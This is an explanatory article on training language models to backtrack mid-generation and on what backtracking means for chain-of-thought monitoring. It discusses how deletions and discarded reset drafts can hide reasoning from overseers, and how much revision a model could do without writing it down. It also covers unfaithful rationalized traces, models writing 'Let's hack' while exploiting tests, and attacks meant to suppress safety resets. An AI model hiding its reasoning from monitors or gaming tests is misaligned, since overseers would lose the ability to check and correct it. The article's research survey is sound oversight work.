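# Training language models to backtrack mid-generation, and what it means for oversight

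## How a model writes step by step, and what it means to backtrack

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time. A token can be a short word, a fragment of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. A model backtracks when it abandons or changes something it has already generated. Researchers have trained models to do this in two main ways. Some models use a command that deletes earlier text, while others use ordinary words, writing "wait" and then a correction. Developers want backtracking because it can let a model recover from an early mistake. It also matters to people who supervise a model by reading its written reasoning, because it changes the text available to them.

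An ordinary language model cannot go back. At each step the network takes all the text so far, meaning the user's prompt plus its own output, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, attaches it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

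$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, and once the software has drawn a token, it does not go back to change it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes the token as "irrevocably appended". A bad draw near the start becomes part of the input for every later token, so small errors can compound.

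### Reasoning traces and the reward behind them

Models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) dates the practice to 2022, when users found that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write out these steps without being asked. The model generates the trace in the same way as its other output, and the trace can help because it becomes input for the tokens that follow.

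Models learn to write useful traces mostly through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final result and does not grade the steps that led to it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a very pure case. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A rule-based program checked the format and compared the answer with the known solution. The training algorithm sampled a group of responses to each question and made the better-scoring ones more likely. During training, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer.

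Nobody had taught the model to reconsider, but at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Guo and colleagues call this change an "aha moment". In their example, the model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes "wait" several times and says it will reevaluate. It then squares both sides, which was also its first step. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found that phrases opening with "wait" or "alternatively" often mark reconsideration. The reward doesn't distinguish a "wait" that repairs an error from one in a response that would have been correct anyway.

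### One slip, three ways

Suppose a model has to count the pens in 14 boxes of 12, plus 35 loose ones. The boxes hold 168 pens, so the total is 203. Now suppose that in each of three runs, the software happens to pick "158" instead of "168".

In the first run, the model writes "14 × 12 = 158. 158 + 35 = 193" and carries on. The addition is correct, but the answer is wrong because the multiplication is. A monitor is a person or a second model that reads the trace to judge or predict the first model's behavior. The error is visible in the trace, but nothing in the text flags it, so the monitor has to redo the multiplication to notice it.

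In the second run the model continues: "14 × 12 = 158. Wait, 10 × 12 is 120 and 4 × 12 is 48, so that is 168. 168 + 35 = 203." This is revision in text. The monitor sees the wrong number, the reversal (the point where the model abandons that number), and the correction. If the model had rechecked a correct 168 and kept it, that would be self-verification without a reversal. The wrong "158" stays in the context, so all later tokens depend on a text that contains both products.

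The third model has an undo action. It writes "14 × 12 = 158", then emits an undo token, and the software deletes the "158". The model then writes "168" and adds 35 to get 203. The finished text is "14 × 12 = 168. 168 + 35 = 203", the same text a model that made no mistake would have produced. A monitor reading only the finished text can't tell whether a mistake was made and undone, and would need a log of the raw token stream that includes the deletions.

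Undo actions come in several designs. The simplest is a backspace that deletes the preceding token, which Cundy and Ermon (2023) introduced in *SequenceMatch*. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) instead uses a reset token, which the model outputs to abandon an unsafe draft and start the response again. Others can target part of a response. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) uses tokens that mark the start and end of the passage to edit, and in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) the model outputs a type of violation and then the number of tokens to delete. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) applies backtracking to reasoning, with training examples that contain a sound partial solution, then a wrong step, then a backtrack token. Wang and colleagues use a rule to decide when to backtrack. Their system measures how spread out the model's token probabilities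 are over a segment of text, and if that uncertainty passes a threshold, it erases the segment and resamples. After a set number of attempts, it keeps the segment anyway.

| Kind of backtracking | What disappears from the output | What later tokens depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Revision in text | Nothing | Everything, slip included |
| Backspace, Cundy and Ermon | The preceding token | The text as it stood before that token |
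| Reset, *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* | The whole draft before the reset | Everything, abandoned draft included |
| Erasure by threshold, Wang and colleagues | One segment | The text before that segment |

The reset row matters for oversight because there the model keeps working from text that the recipient of the answer never sees.

Even when a model writes out its revisions, outside readers may not see them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine. What a company does release may be a summary, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summarizing can remove the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor would need to judge confidence.

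### Settling early, and arguing backwards

If the second model is stopped just after "158" and made to answer at once, it might well say 193, but it might also say 203. If it says 203, it was already on course for the right answer, whatever the trace looked like. This is called early commitment, when the answer is settled while the trace still reads as undecided. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that it is common in the open models they tested, with hedging and rechecking that continue long after the answer has stopped changing.

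A model can settle on its answer before it finishes writing, and the answer can still be sound. Suppose it works out that 14 × 12 is 168, adds 35 to get 203, and then spends a paragraph confirming that 15 × 12 − 12 is also 168. It reached 203 through the steps it wrote down, and the extra paragraph misleads the reader only by suggesting that the answer was still open.

Rationalization is a different fault, in which something other than the written reasoning determines the answer and the reasoning serves to support it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested for this with pairs of ordinary questions whose correct answers must differ. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared hemispheres and correctly answered No. When asked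 whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, it ignored the hemispheres, argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and wrongly answered No again. In 200 samples of each question, it answered No 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

Across 4,834 such pairs, the share that met Arcuschin and colleagues' criteria for unfaithfulness ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates for reasoning models were already low. The cause is also uncertain. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, which may then change the answer. But they also found that the lean toward Yes or No was partly present in the model's internal activity before any reasoning began, which counts against that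 explanation.

Early commitment concerns when the answer became fixed, while rationalization concerns what fixed it. The literature often doesn't distinguish them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) adopts a split made by Emmons and colleagues in 2025 between "computation", which is text the model needs in order to reach the answer, and "rationalization", which is text written after the model has determined the answer. Under that split, the redundant check of the pens counts as rationalization, even though arithmetic alone produced the 203. A rationalized answer can also be correct, since a model given the right answer may write a derivation to fit it.

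### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how accurately a trace reflects what actually determined the answer. Li and colleagues set a demanding standard for a single step. The model's internal activity must encode the step's content, and that encoding must help cause the output. Monitorability is how well a given monitor can detect a given behavior from the trace. They require this detection to beat a baseline on held-out test cases.

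Researchers can't simply observe a model's computation, so they usually measure faithfulness and monitorability through behavior. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness by giving a second model the first model's answer and trace for one question, then asking it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly altered question. The score is how much the trace improves the accuracy of these predictions. In the monitorability test, an intervention changes the model's answer, and a monitor must detect the influence from the trace alone. The score is the share of influenced cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything gets zero.

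METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) shows that a model's written reasoning can give a false account of how it reached an answer and still be informative to a reader. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems too hard for them to solve, together with a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue. In one of METR's toy traces, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". After some unsuccessful work on the real problem, the trace attributes the multiplication of 8 by 2 to a dream, then adds 7 to 16 to get 23. This is a false account of where the numbers came from, but a reader can see that the sum has nothing to do with the problem.

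METR then had OpenAI's o3 read real traces without seeing the prompt or the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It still caught 99% on average when the clues were so easy that the model needed no written working, even though those traces often failed to acknowledge the clue. However, METR had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to get models to rely on the clues, and that may have made them more open about it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) goes further and objects to treating every unmentioned clue as unfaithfulness.

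A monitor can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether the trace is faithful. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models a piece of code, another model's security analysis of it, that model's trace and answer, and the reference answer. The jury's three-way verdicts on one model's analyses matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. Unfaithful traces cannot explain this result, because comparing an analysis with a reference does not require a faithful trace. Two human raters with the same material agreed moderately well. A monitorability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the monitor is named.

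### Why overseers read traces at all

The standard case for monitoring a model's reasoning trace comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The case rests partly on how transformers, the networks behind nearly all leading models, are built. Within one pass, information moves upward through a fixed number of layers, and a result computed near the top can get back to the bottom only as a written token. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and they expect many of the most serious kinds of misbehavior, such as covert sabotage, to require that much reasoning.

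They also describe a propensity to think out loud, meaning that models often write down reasoning they could have left unwritten. Models exploiting a flaw in a test have written lines such as "Let's hack". Outcome-based training helps preserve this tendency because the reward does not directly penalize such a line in the trace, though it may well penalize the same words in the answer.

The paper acknowledges several limits to using the trace for oversight. A model has to write some of its reasoning in the trace, but a human may not understand it, and the part that would reveal wrongdoing may be elsewhere. Some serious harms may require little reasoning. Changes in training or design could also make the trace less useful for oversight.

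Later experiments have mostly supported the necessity argument. Dhoot and colleagues put wrong answers in the prompts of eleven models as hints, some stated openly and others requiring a calculation to decode. All eleven models followed the open hints more than expected by chance, often without mentioning them. With the harder hints, the rate at which models followed a hint without acknowledging it fell close to chance in most models. The experiment cannot show whether a model failed to decode a hint or was less inclined to use it. The results also supported the propensity argument, since models usually wrote out the calculation even when they could decode the hint without writing anything. Dhoot and colleagues warn that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor. Korbak and colleagues had urged developers to test monitorability and publish the results, and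 the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is one report that does so.

This case only partly applies to backtracking. If the model in the second run needed to write "120" and "48" to find its error, the necessity argument applies to the repair. It does not apply to a "wait" that the model did not need. An undo action also removes part of the record that overseers hoped to read.

### Two questions about a reversal

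A visible reversal may not change what the model will answer. In the pens example, forcing an answer just after "158" and again after the correction tests this directly. If the answers are 193 and then 203, the reversal changed the outcome. If both are 203, the correction changed only the text.

The other question is whether reversals make the trace more or less reliable to monitor, and answering the first question doesn't settle it. An undo action can correct a wrong answer and leave nothing for a monitor to read. A "wait" that changes nothing may still point a monitor to the step most worth checking, or it may lead the monitor to assume that the model has already checked that step.

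## Why early errors persist in theory, and what an undo action changes

During training, a language model predicts the next token in an existing text, then receives the real token even if its prediction was wrong. This is called teacher forcing. In use, the model's own tokens become its input, so one bad token can leave it continuing a kind of text that was rare in its training data. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

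Imitation learning, an older field in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, has a standard estimate of how errors accumulate. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, and an error can spoil every step after it. An error at step $t$ can then spoil up to $T - t$ further steps, and the expected total grows roughly as $\varepsilon T^2/2$, so doubling the length quadruples it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* that researchers still dispute how much exposure bias matters in practice.

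Quadratic growth is not inevitable. For deterministic experts, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a bound that does not contain $T$ at all:

$$D^2_{\mathrm{Hel}} \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole sequences. $N$ is the number of training sequences, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ and assumes that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly.

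When no candidate model fits the data exactly, errors can grow with length even without exposure bias. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model with one adjustable number that has to serve two contexts. In the common context, the correct output is a string of fair coin flips. In the rare one, which occurs once in $T$ times, the correct output is all ones. A poor fit in the rare context adds to the loss at each of its $T$ tokens, which cancels out the context's rarity, so training sets the number to suit the rare context and fits the common one badly. More data doesn't help. The resulting error can be larger than the best available model's by a factor of order $T$. Better algorithms reduce that factor to order $\sqrt{T}$, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm that must return a model of the same kind can do better in the worst case. These proofs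 cover simple linear models of binary sequences, so they show that the problem can occur but don't estimate how often it occurs in a transformer.

### False alarms in a 200-step output

In the simplest model of compounding errors, each step independently has probability $e$ of an error, and any error ruins the output. The share of error-free outputs after $T$ steps is then $(1-e)^T$. With a 1% error rate and 200 steps, that share is about 13%.

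Now let the model backtrack. It catches and repairs a share $d$ of its errors, but it also retracts a share $f$ of its correct steps and replaces a share $w$ of those with something wrong. The clean share becomes

$$\bigl(1 - e(1-d) - (1-e)fw\bigr)^T$$

| Behavior, with a 1% error rate and 200 steps | Surviving errors per step | Clean outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No backtracking | 1.00% | 13% |
| Repairs 80% of errors, no false alarms | 0.20% | 67% |
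| Repairs 80%, retracts 0.5% of correct steps, gets half of those wrong | 0.45% | 41% |
| Repairs every error, same false alarms | 0.25% | 61% |

Surprisingly, the model in the last row, which catches every error but occasionally retracts a correct step, does worse than one that misses a fifth of its errors but never retracts a correct step. Correct steps outnumber errors by 99 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If the model retracted more than about 1.6% of its correct steps, it would do better without backtracking.

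In practice, errors depend on one another, and some are not fatal. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the $(1-e)^n$ argument to Yann LeCun and objects that it is exact only if errors are independent, whereas a transformer attends to everything it has already written. Dependence can also make further errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a dictionary, then edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Larger models were just as prone to it, but models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer were not.

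### SequenceMatch and the backspace

Self-conditioning is a reason to delete an error instead of writing a correction after it. Cundy and Ermon built SequenceMatch around that idea two years earlier. They treat writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, and each action either appends a token from the vocabulary or deletes the last one with a backspace. An end token stops the process.

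They then ask how often each pair of state and action comes up. This is the occupancy measure:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(a \mid s)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s)$$

Here $p(a \mid s)$ is the model's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the discount $\gamma$, just below 1, gives later steps less weight. Training moves the model's occupancy measure toward that of human text. Ordinary likelihood training uses only states that occur in the data, so it barely constrains the model's behavior after an error. SequenceMatch also uses states from text the model generated.

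To do this without training a second network as a critic, Cundy and Ermon read rewards off the model's own scores. Let $\ell(a \mid s)$ be the network's raw score for an action, $V(s)$ the log of the summed exponentials of all the scores in state $s$, and $s'$ the next state. The implied reward is $r = \ell(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s')$, and the core of the objective is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\bigl[\phi(\alpha r)\bigr] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\bigl[V(s)-\gamma V(s')\bigr] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\bigl[V(s)-\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

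with $\phi(x) = x - x^2/4$ and $\alpha$ a constant. The first term pushes up the reward for what human writers did, and the square inside $\phi$ keeps that reward from growing without limit. The last term brings in the model's own samples, and an added penalty keeps the implied rewards on those samples small. If $\alpha$ shrinks to zero and there is no backspace, the objective reduces to likelihood training with later tokens discounted.

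A backspace takes less computation than a richer edit, such as changing a word in the middle of the text. A transformer stores intermediate results for every token it has processed in a key-value cache, and each entry depends only on the tokens up to that point. Deleting the last token therefore means dropping the last entry, which takes almost no computation, whereas changing an earlier word would invalidate every entry after it. Training is more awkward, because a list of actions such as "a, b, backspace" is not itself a text. Cundy and Ermon convert such lists into inputs and attention masks that let the network process them in one pass. They also insert random wrong tokens, each followed by a backspace, so that the training data includes examples of the action.

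Cundy and Ermon tested SequenceMatch on Llama-2-7b. With 5,000 training questions on sums in unusual number bases, it beat both likelihood training and plain imitation, though only slightly when the training data contained no inserted errors. They also gave the trained model four partial answers that began with wrong digits, and it deleted the wrong digits every time. Two of the four final answers printed in the paper are correct, although Cundy and Ermon count three.

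The results on ordinary web text are more informative about the backspace itself. On MAUVE, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely generated text resembles human text, likelihood training scored 0.85, likelihood training with a backspace scored 0.84, and SequenceMatch scored 0.91. Adding the backspace alone therefore did not improve the score. Cundy and Ermon do not report the new objective without a backspace on this test, so it is unclear how much the backspace contributed to SequenceMatch's gain.

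A more recent paper, *Reviser* (Diab, 2026), measures both kinds of mistake in the calculation above for a small language model that can insert, delete and move a cursor. When the model had just typed a token twice, it deleted the duplicate 85% to 87% of the time. It deleted correct tokens 1% to 4% of the time, a range that includes the 1.6% break-even point, though a needless deletion does little harm if the model types the same token again. The model rarely caught wrong words that were plausible in context, and those errors matter most in reasoning.

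### What a deletion removes

After a backspace, the model has the same next-token probabilities as before the error. If the error was an unlucky 1% draw, the second attempt will almost certainly go better. If the model gave the wrong token a probability of 90%, it will probably write it again, and with software that always picks the most likely token, it would write and delete the same token repeatedly. Deletion removes the error that would have affected later steps, but it also removes the evidence that this path failed, whereas revision in text keeps both the error and the evidence. Reviser is an exception among deleting systems because its network reads the full history of its actions, including deletions.

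The number of tokens deleted also matters, because a visible error often has an earlier cause. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) took unfinished texts at the point where a trained model was about to go wrong. The model completed 33% of them correctly when it continued without deleting anything. Deleting one token first raised that to 37%, and deleting eight raised it to 79%.

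Even an inaccurate method of deciding when to delete text can work well enough, given time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies generation guided by a separate checker that scores unfinished text. In one example, the task is to write random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* that contain no *c*, and the checker slightly overrates any string ending in *a*, by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. A generator that cannot delete picks *a* slightly too often at every step, and after $T$ steps its output has drifted from the intended distribution by an amount that grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$.

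The VGB algorithm can also move backward. It adds a token with a probability proportional to the model's probability for that token times the checker's score for the longer text. It deletes the last token with a probability proportional to the checker's score for the current text. If the checker overrates a text, the algorithm is more likely to move to it but also more likely to back out of it, and the two effects cancel. The algorithm then produces finished texts in the right proportions, provided that the checker scores finished texts exactly and its scores for unfinished texts are never off by more than a constant factor. For an output of $T$ steps, the running time grows as $T^3$, or $T^2$ with a refinement, whereas forward generation takes time proportional to $T$. Even with the refinement, the extra factor of $T$ alone is a 200-fold increase for a 200-step output.

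### Why a model might miss its own errors

All of this presupposes that something detects the error. Models often correct a mistake in a user's text and leave the same mistake standing in their own, a pattern called the self-correction blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They write $h_t$ for the network's internal state at step $t$ and multiply together the matrices that describe how each state responds to a small change in the one before:

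$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

The spectral radius of $F_T$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, determines whether a disturbance grows or fades under repeated multiplication by the matrix. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot exists exactly when the spectral radius is at least 1. They assume that the responses are bounded, that each state equals the previous one plus a differentiable update, and that the largest eigenvalue is unique.

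Their measurements are consistent with the claim. They report spectral radii of 1.31 and 1.22 for two conventionally trained models with blind-spot rates above 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with rates below 10%. But the two pairs were also trained differently, which could explain the difference in blind-spot rates on its own.

The proof is weaker than the correlation. It shows that a disturbance persists and assumes that the model therefore cannot detect it, but a growing disturbance might instead be easier to detect. The second assumption is also doubtful. In a transformer, the running sum of updates passes through the layers at a single token, while information from earlier tokens reaches later ones through attention and through the discrete token that was sampled.

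According to a further theorem, a marker such as "wait" triggers correction if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the spectral radius. When $\rho$ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative and any marker exceeds it, so the theorem is uninformative in the range where the blind spot is supposed to exist. Petrova and Vejsiu concede this. Their derivation also arrives at the opposite inequality to the one in the theorem, and they illustrate the success of "wait" at $\rho = 0.95$, where by their own account there is no blind spot. The theory does not yet explain the blind spot, though the spectral radius may turn out to be a useful diagnostic.

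### What reflection adds

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, study what written expressions of doubt contribute to reasoning. They track the model's uncertainty about the answer $Y$, written as the entropy $H(Y \mid s_t)$ given the text $s_t$ so far, and separate expressions of doubt from ordinary working. They assume that ordinary working recovers from a wrong turn only when it runs into a visible contradiction. Many wrong turns never produce one, and the text stays coherent while drifting away from the right answer. The model can express doubt even when no contradiction has appeared.

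Their central result is that occasional doubts are enough. If the model expresses doubt with probability at least $q$ at each step while its uncertainty is above a threshold $\eta$, and each doubt lowers the uncertainty by at least $\delta$, then the expected number of steps to reach the threshold is at most

$$\frac{H_0 - \eta}{q\,\delta}$$

where $H_0$ is the initial uncertainty. Going from 3 bits to half a bit, with a doubt on one step in twenty and half a bit gained from each, takes at most 100 steps on average. Nearly all the work is done by the assumption that every doubt helps by a fixed amount. And low uncertainty is not the same as being right, since a model can become certain of a wrong answer.

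The experiments give that assumption partial support. Kim and colleagues took failed solutions from two base models, cut them off at various points and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15% of the failures then reached the right answer. Without the phrase, restarting from a point 90% of the way through rescued almost none. Every solution in this test was already wrong, so the test could not show how many correct solutions the phrase would have ruined. The evidence on that is only indirect. In four reasoning models, an average of 24.4% of the corrections that began from doubt alone occurred in a solution that was actually wrong. At that rate, false alarms outnumber justified ones by three to one. Even if every justified doubt led to a repair, the habit would produce more correct answers overall only if fewer than about a third of the false alarms spoiled a correct solution.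 This is easier to achieve when a model revises in text than when it deletes, because the correct step is still there to return to.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) starts from similar mathematics but predicts the opposite, that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its own answer without outside information. This is hard to dispute in the strict sense of information theory, because the question "what is 14 × 12?" already determines the answer, and nothing the model writes can add to that. But a network with limited computation per token may not be able to work out the answer in one step, and writing down the partial products 120 and 48 makes the rest easy. Rechecking therefore helps when it adds computation that the first attempt skipped, but it should help much less when the model is missing a fact.

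### Returning to an earlier branch

Backtracking in a search means returning to the last point with an untried option. A model that can only append text has to do this by writing more text. Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026) show in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* that a very small transformer can do it. The transformer performs depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next. Each written step names the current position. If that position has an unvisited neighbor, the next step moves there and records the current position as the neighbor's parent. Otherwise, the next step returns to the current position's parent.

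In a tree where A leads to B and C, and B leads to D, the trace starting from A reads B, D, B, A, C, A. The second B and both A's are backtracking steps. They are ordinary tokens, and attention can find the parent by looking up the earlier step that recorded it. Two layers are enough, with attention heads that each select a single earlier position. Dutta and colleagues built this construction by hand, so it shows that a transformer can represent backtracking, but not whether trained models learn to do it this way.

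A trace like this grows with every dead end. Deleting dead ends saves space, an advantage *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) points out for models that can also delete and rewrite. But the search then needs some other record of which branches have been tried.

### How much revision can go unwritten

A model may also reconsider without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues argued that long chains of dependent steps have to pass through the trace, and Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified how long in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between one readable point and the next. To compute it, they break the network into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit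 of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Nobody knows how to find that circuit, so the published figures are upper bounds.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The text length $T$ has little effect. The formula for the largest model is $11322 + 20\log_2 T$, so doubling the text adds only 20 operations.

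These figures count single additions and multiplications, and a network uses many of those for anything a person would call a step of reasoning. Still, they leave ample room for a short revision. A model could work out 14 × 12 wrongly in its early layers, correct the result in later ones and write only "168". The bound limits only sequential steps, so a model could also compare several candidate answers in parallel before it writes any of them. If the bound holds, a model cannot carry out a long revision unseen when each step needs the result of the one before. The absence of a "wait" is therefore weak evidence that a model did not reconsider something small, but stronger evidence that it did not rework a long argument.

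The measured depth depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal test for this. The choice can matter a lot for diffusion models, which draft a whole passage at once and refine it over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the depth of one such model at 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can read the intermediate drafts. If they can't, the depth is multiplied by roughly the number of passes, which is at most 48 and usually 12 to 16. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers a stricter rule that would put diffusion models in the high-depth class even if people can read the drafts.

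A draft abandoned by a reset stays in the model's context, so it can serve as a hidden step in a longer calculation, while a token deleted by a simple backspace cannot. With resets, the model's chain of reasoning runs through every discarded draft, but an overseer may see only the final answer. The bound for a single token then no longer limits what the model could have worked out before giving that answer.

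## Training models to discard text they have already written

A model has to recognize an error before it can delete it. The best-developed systems for discarding text target harmful content, which is often easier to recognize after the fact than a mistake in reasoning. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* starts from the observation that developers cannot foresee every prompt that will produce an unsafe answer, but a model may be able to tell from the first few words that its answer has become unsafe.

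Training has to teach the model to recover from a bad passage without teaching it to write one. The usual solution is to include the bad passage in the training example as context but leave it out of the loss, so the model learns what should follow the passage but isn't trained to produce it. Diab does the same with single wrong tokens, training the network to predict the deletion and the right token.

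### Resetting the whole answer

The reset method needs a prompt $x$, a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$. A safety classifier checks random openings of the unsafe answer until it finds one that is already unsafe. Call that opening $u$ and the reset token $R$. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples, the loss for each example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(R, y^+ \mid x, u) - \log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

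The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe opening and then give the safe answer. The second is ordinary training on the safe answer.

This stage changed little. On the safety test prompts, the fine-tuned models reset only 2.4% of the time (Gemma-2-2B) and 0.2% of the time (Llama-3-8B). Most of the effect came from the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In one kind of pair, the preferred text is the unsafe opening, a reset and a safe answer, while the rejected text is the full unsafe answer. If $v$ is the rest of the unsafe answer, both texts begin with $u$, and the comparison reduces to

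$$\log p(u, R, y^+ \mid x) - \log p(u, v \mid x) = \log p(R, y^+ \mid x, u) - \log p(v \mid x, u)$$

The probability of the opening cancels out, so the pair trains the model to retract an unsafe draft without directly making the draft more or less likely.

A second kind of pair is supposed to discourage needless resets. The preferred text is a safe answer, and the rejected text is the start of a safe answer, followed by a reset and an unsafe answer. Training therefore penalizes a needless reset only when something unsafe follows it. The paper also mentions using a needless reset followed by another safe answer, but does not test this.

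The abandoned draft stays in the model's context but never reaches the user, and the method assumes at most one reset per answer. Across 1,033 safety prompts, Llama gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% after the same training without resets. Gemma's rate was 6.1%, compared with 10.8%. Resets reduced helpfulness slightly or not at all. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, Llama scored 7.12 with resets and 6.68 without, while Gemma scored 4.96 with resets and 5.20 without.

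The models also reset far more often than they needed to. After preference training, Llama reset on 49.9% of the safety prompts and Gemma on 60.6%. The paper mentions false positives but gives no rate for them. If Llama's first drafts were unsafe about as often as answers from the version without resets, about nine in ten resets discarded a safe draft. In one example from the paper, the model refuses a request, resets and refuses again, a pattern that neither kind of training pair penalizes.

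On these prompts, resets delayed the first useful word by about a second and reduced useful output per second by about 12%. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. An operator can lower the reset token's score during generation. A small reduction removed most of the delay with little change in safety, but a large one doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

The benefit was larger when the model sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one. With random sampling, Llama gave unsafe answers 14.4% of the time without resets and 2.8% with them. Resets also helped against four kinds of attack, including one designed to keep the reset token from appearing. The attacks on Llama succeeded between 62.5% and 85% of the time without resets, and between 2.6% and 37% with them.

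### Replacing only the faulty passage

A reset is wasteful when a long answer contains one bad sentence. *BSAFE* (short for "backtracking for safety"; Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pages of correct code with a single offensive comment. The model writes a marker naming the broken policy, such as the one on toxicity, then copies the faulty passage word for word. After a second marker, it writes a safe replacement and continues the answer. The copy shows exactly which words to replace, but the model writes the harmful passage twice. In the training sequences, the rest of the answer follows both the copy and the replacement, so the model learns to continue with both in its context.

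Each policy has its own marker, so an operator can make one kind of correction less frequent without changing the others. A medical researcher, for instance, might not want the model to retract medical information.

To make the training data, Sel and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions with answers that start normally and then turn harmful, plus a safe replacement for each harmful passage. They tested each model by starting its answer with text that was already turning harmful, then measuring how often the model continued harmfully. On 100 such cases, four small Gemma and Llama models did so 52% to 69% of the time after ordinary instruction tuning and 6% to 9% of the time with span replacement.

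For Gemma 2 9B, the paper also reports 45% for a resetting method, against 9% for span replacement. This resetting method trains a model to switch from harmful openings to refusals, but it lacks the preference stage that made the reset token effective in the method described above. The test cases also put the harm in the middle of an answer, where span replacement should have its greatest advantage.

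Scores on two mathematics benchmarks changed by at most half a point, which Sel and colleagues took as evidence that the method does not make a model less useful. They do not report how often the method replaced a harmless passage.

### Naming the violation and stepping back

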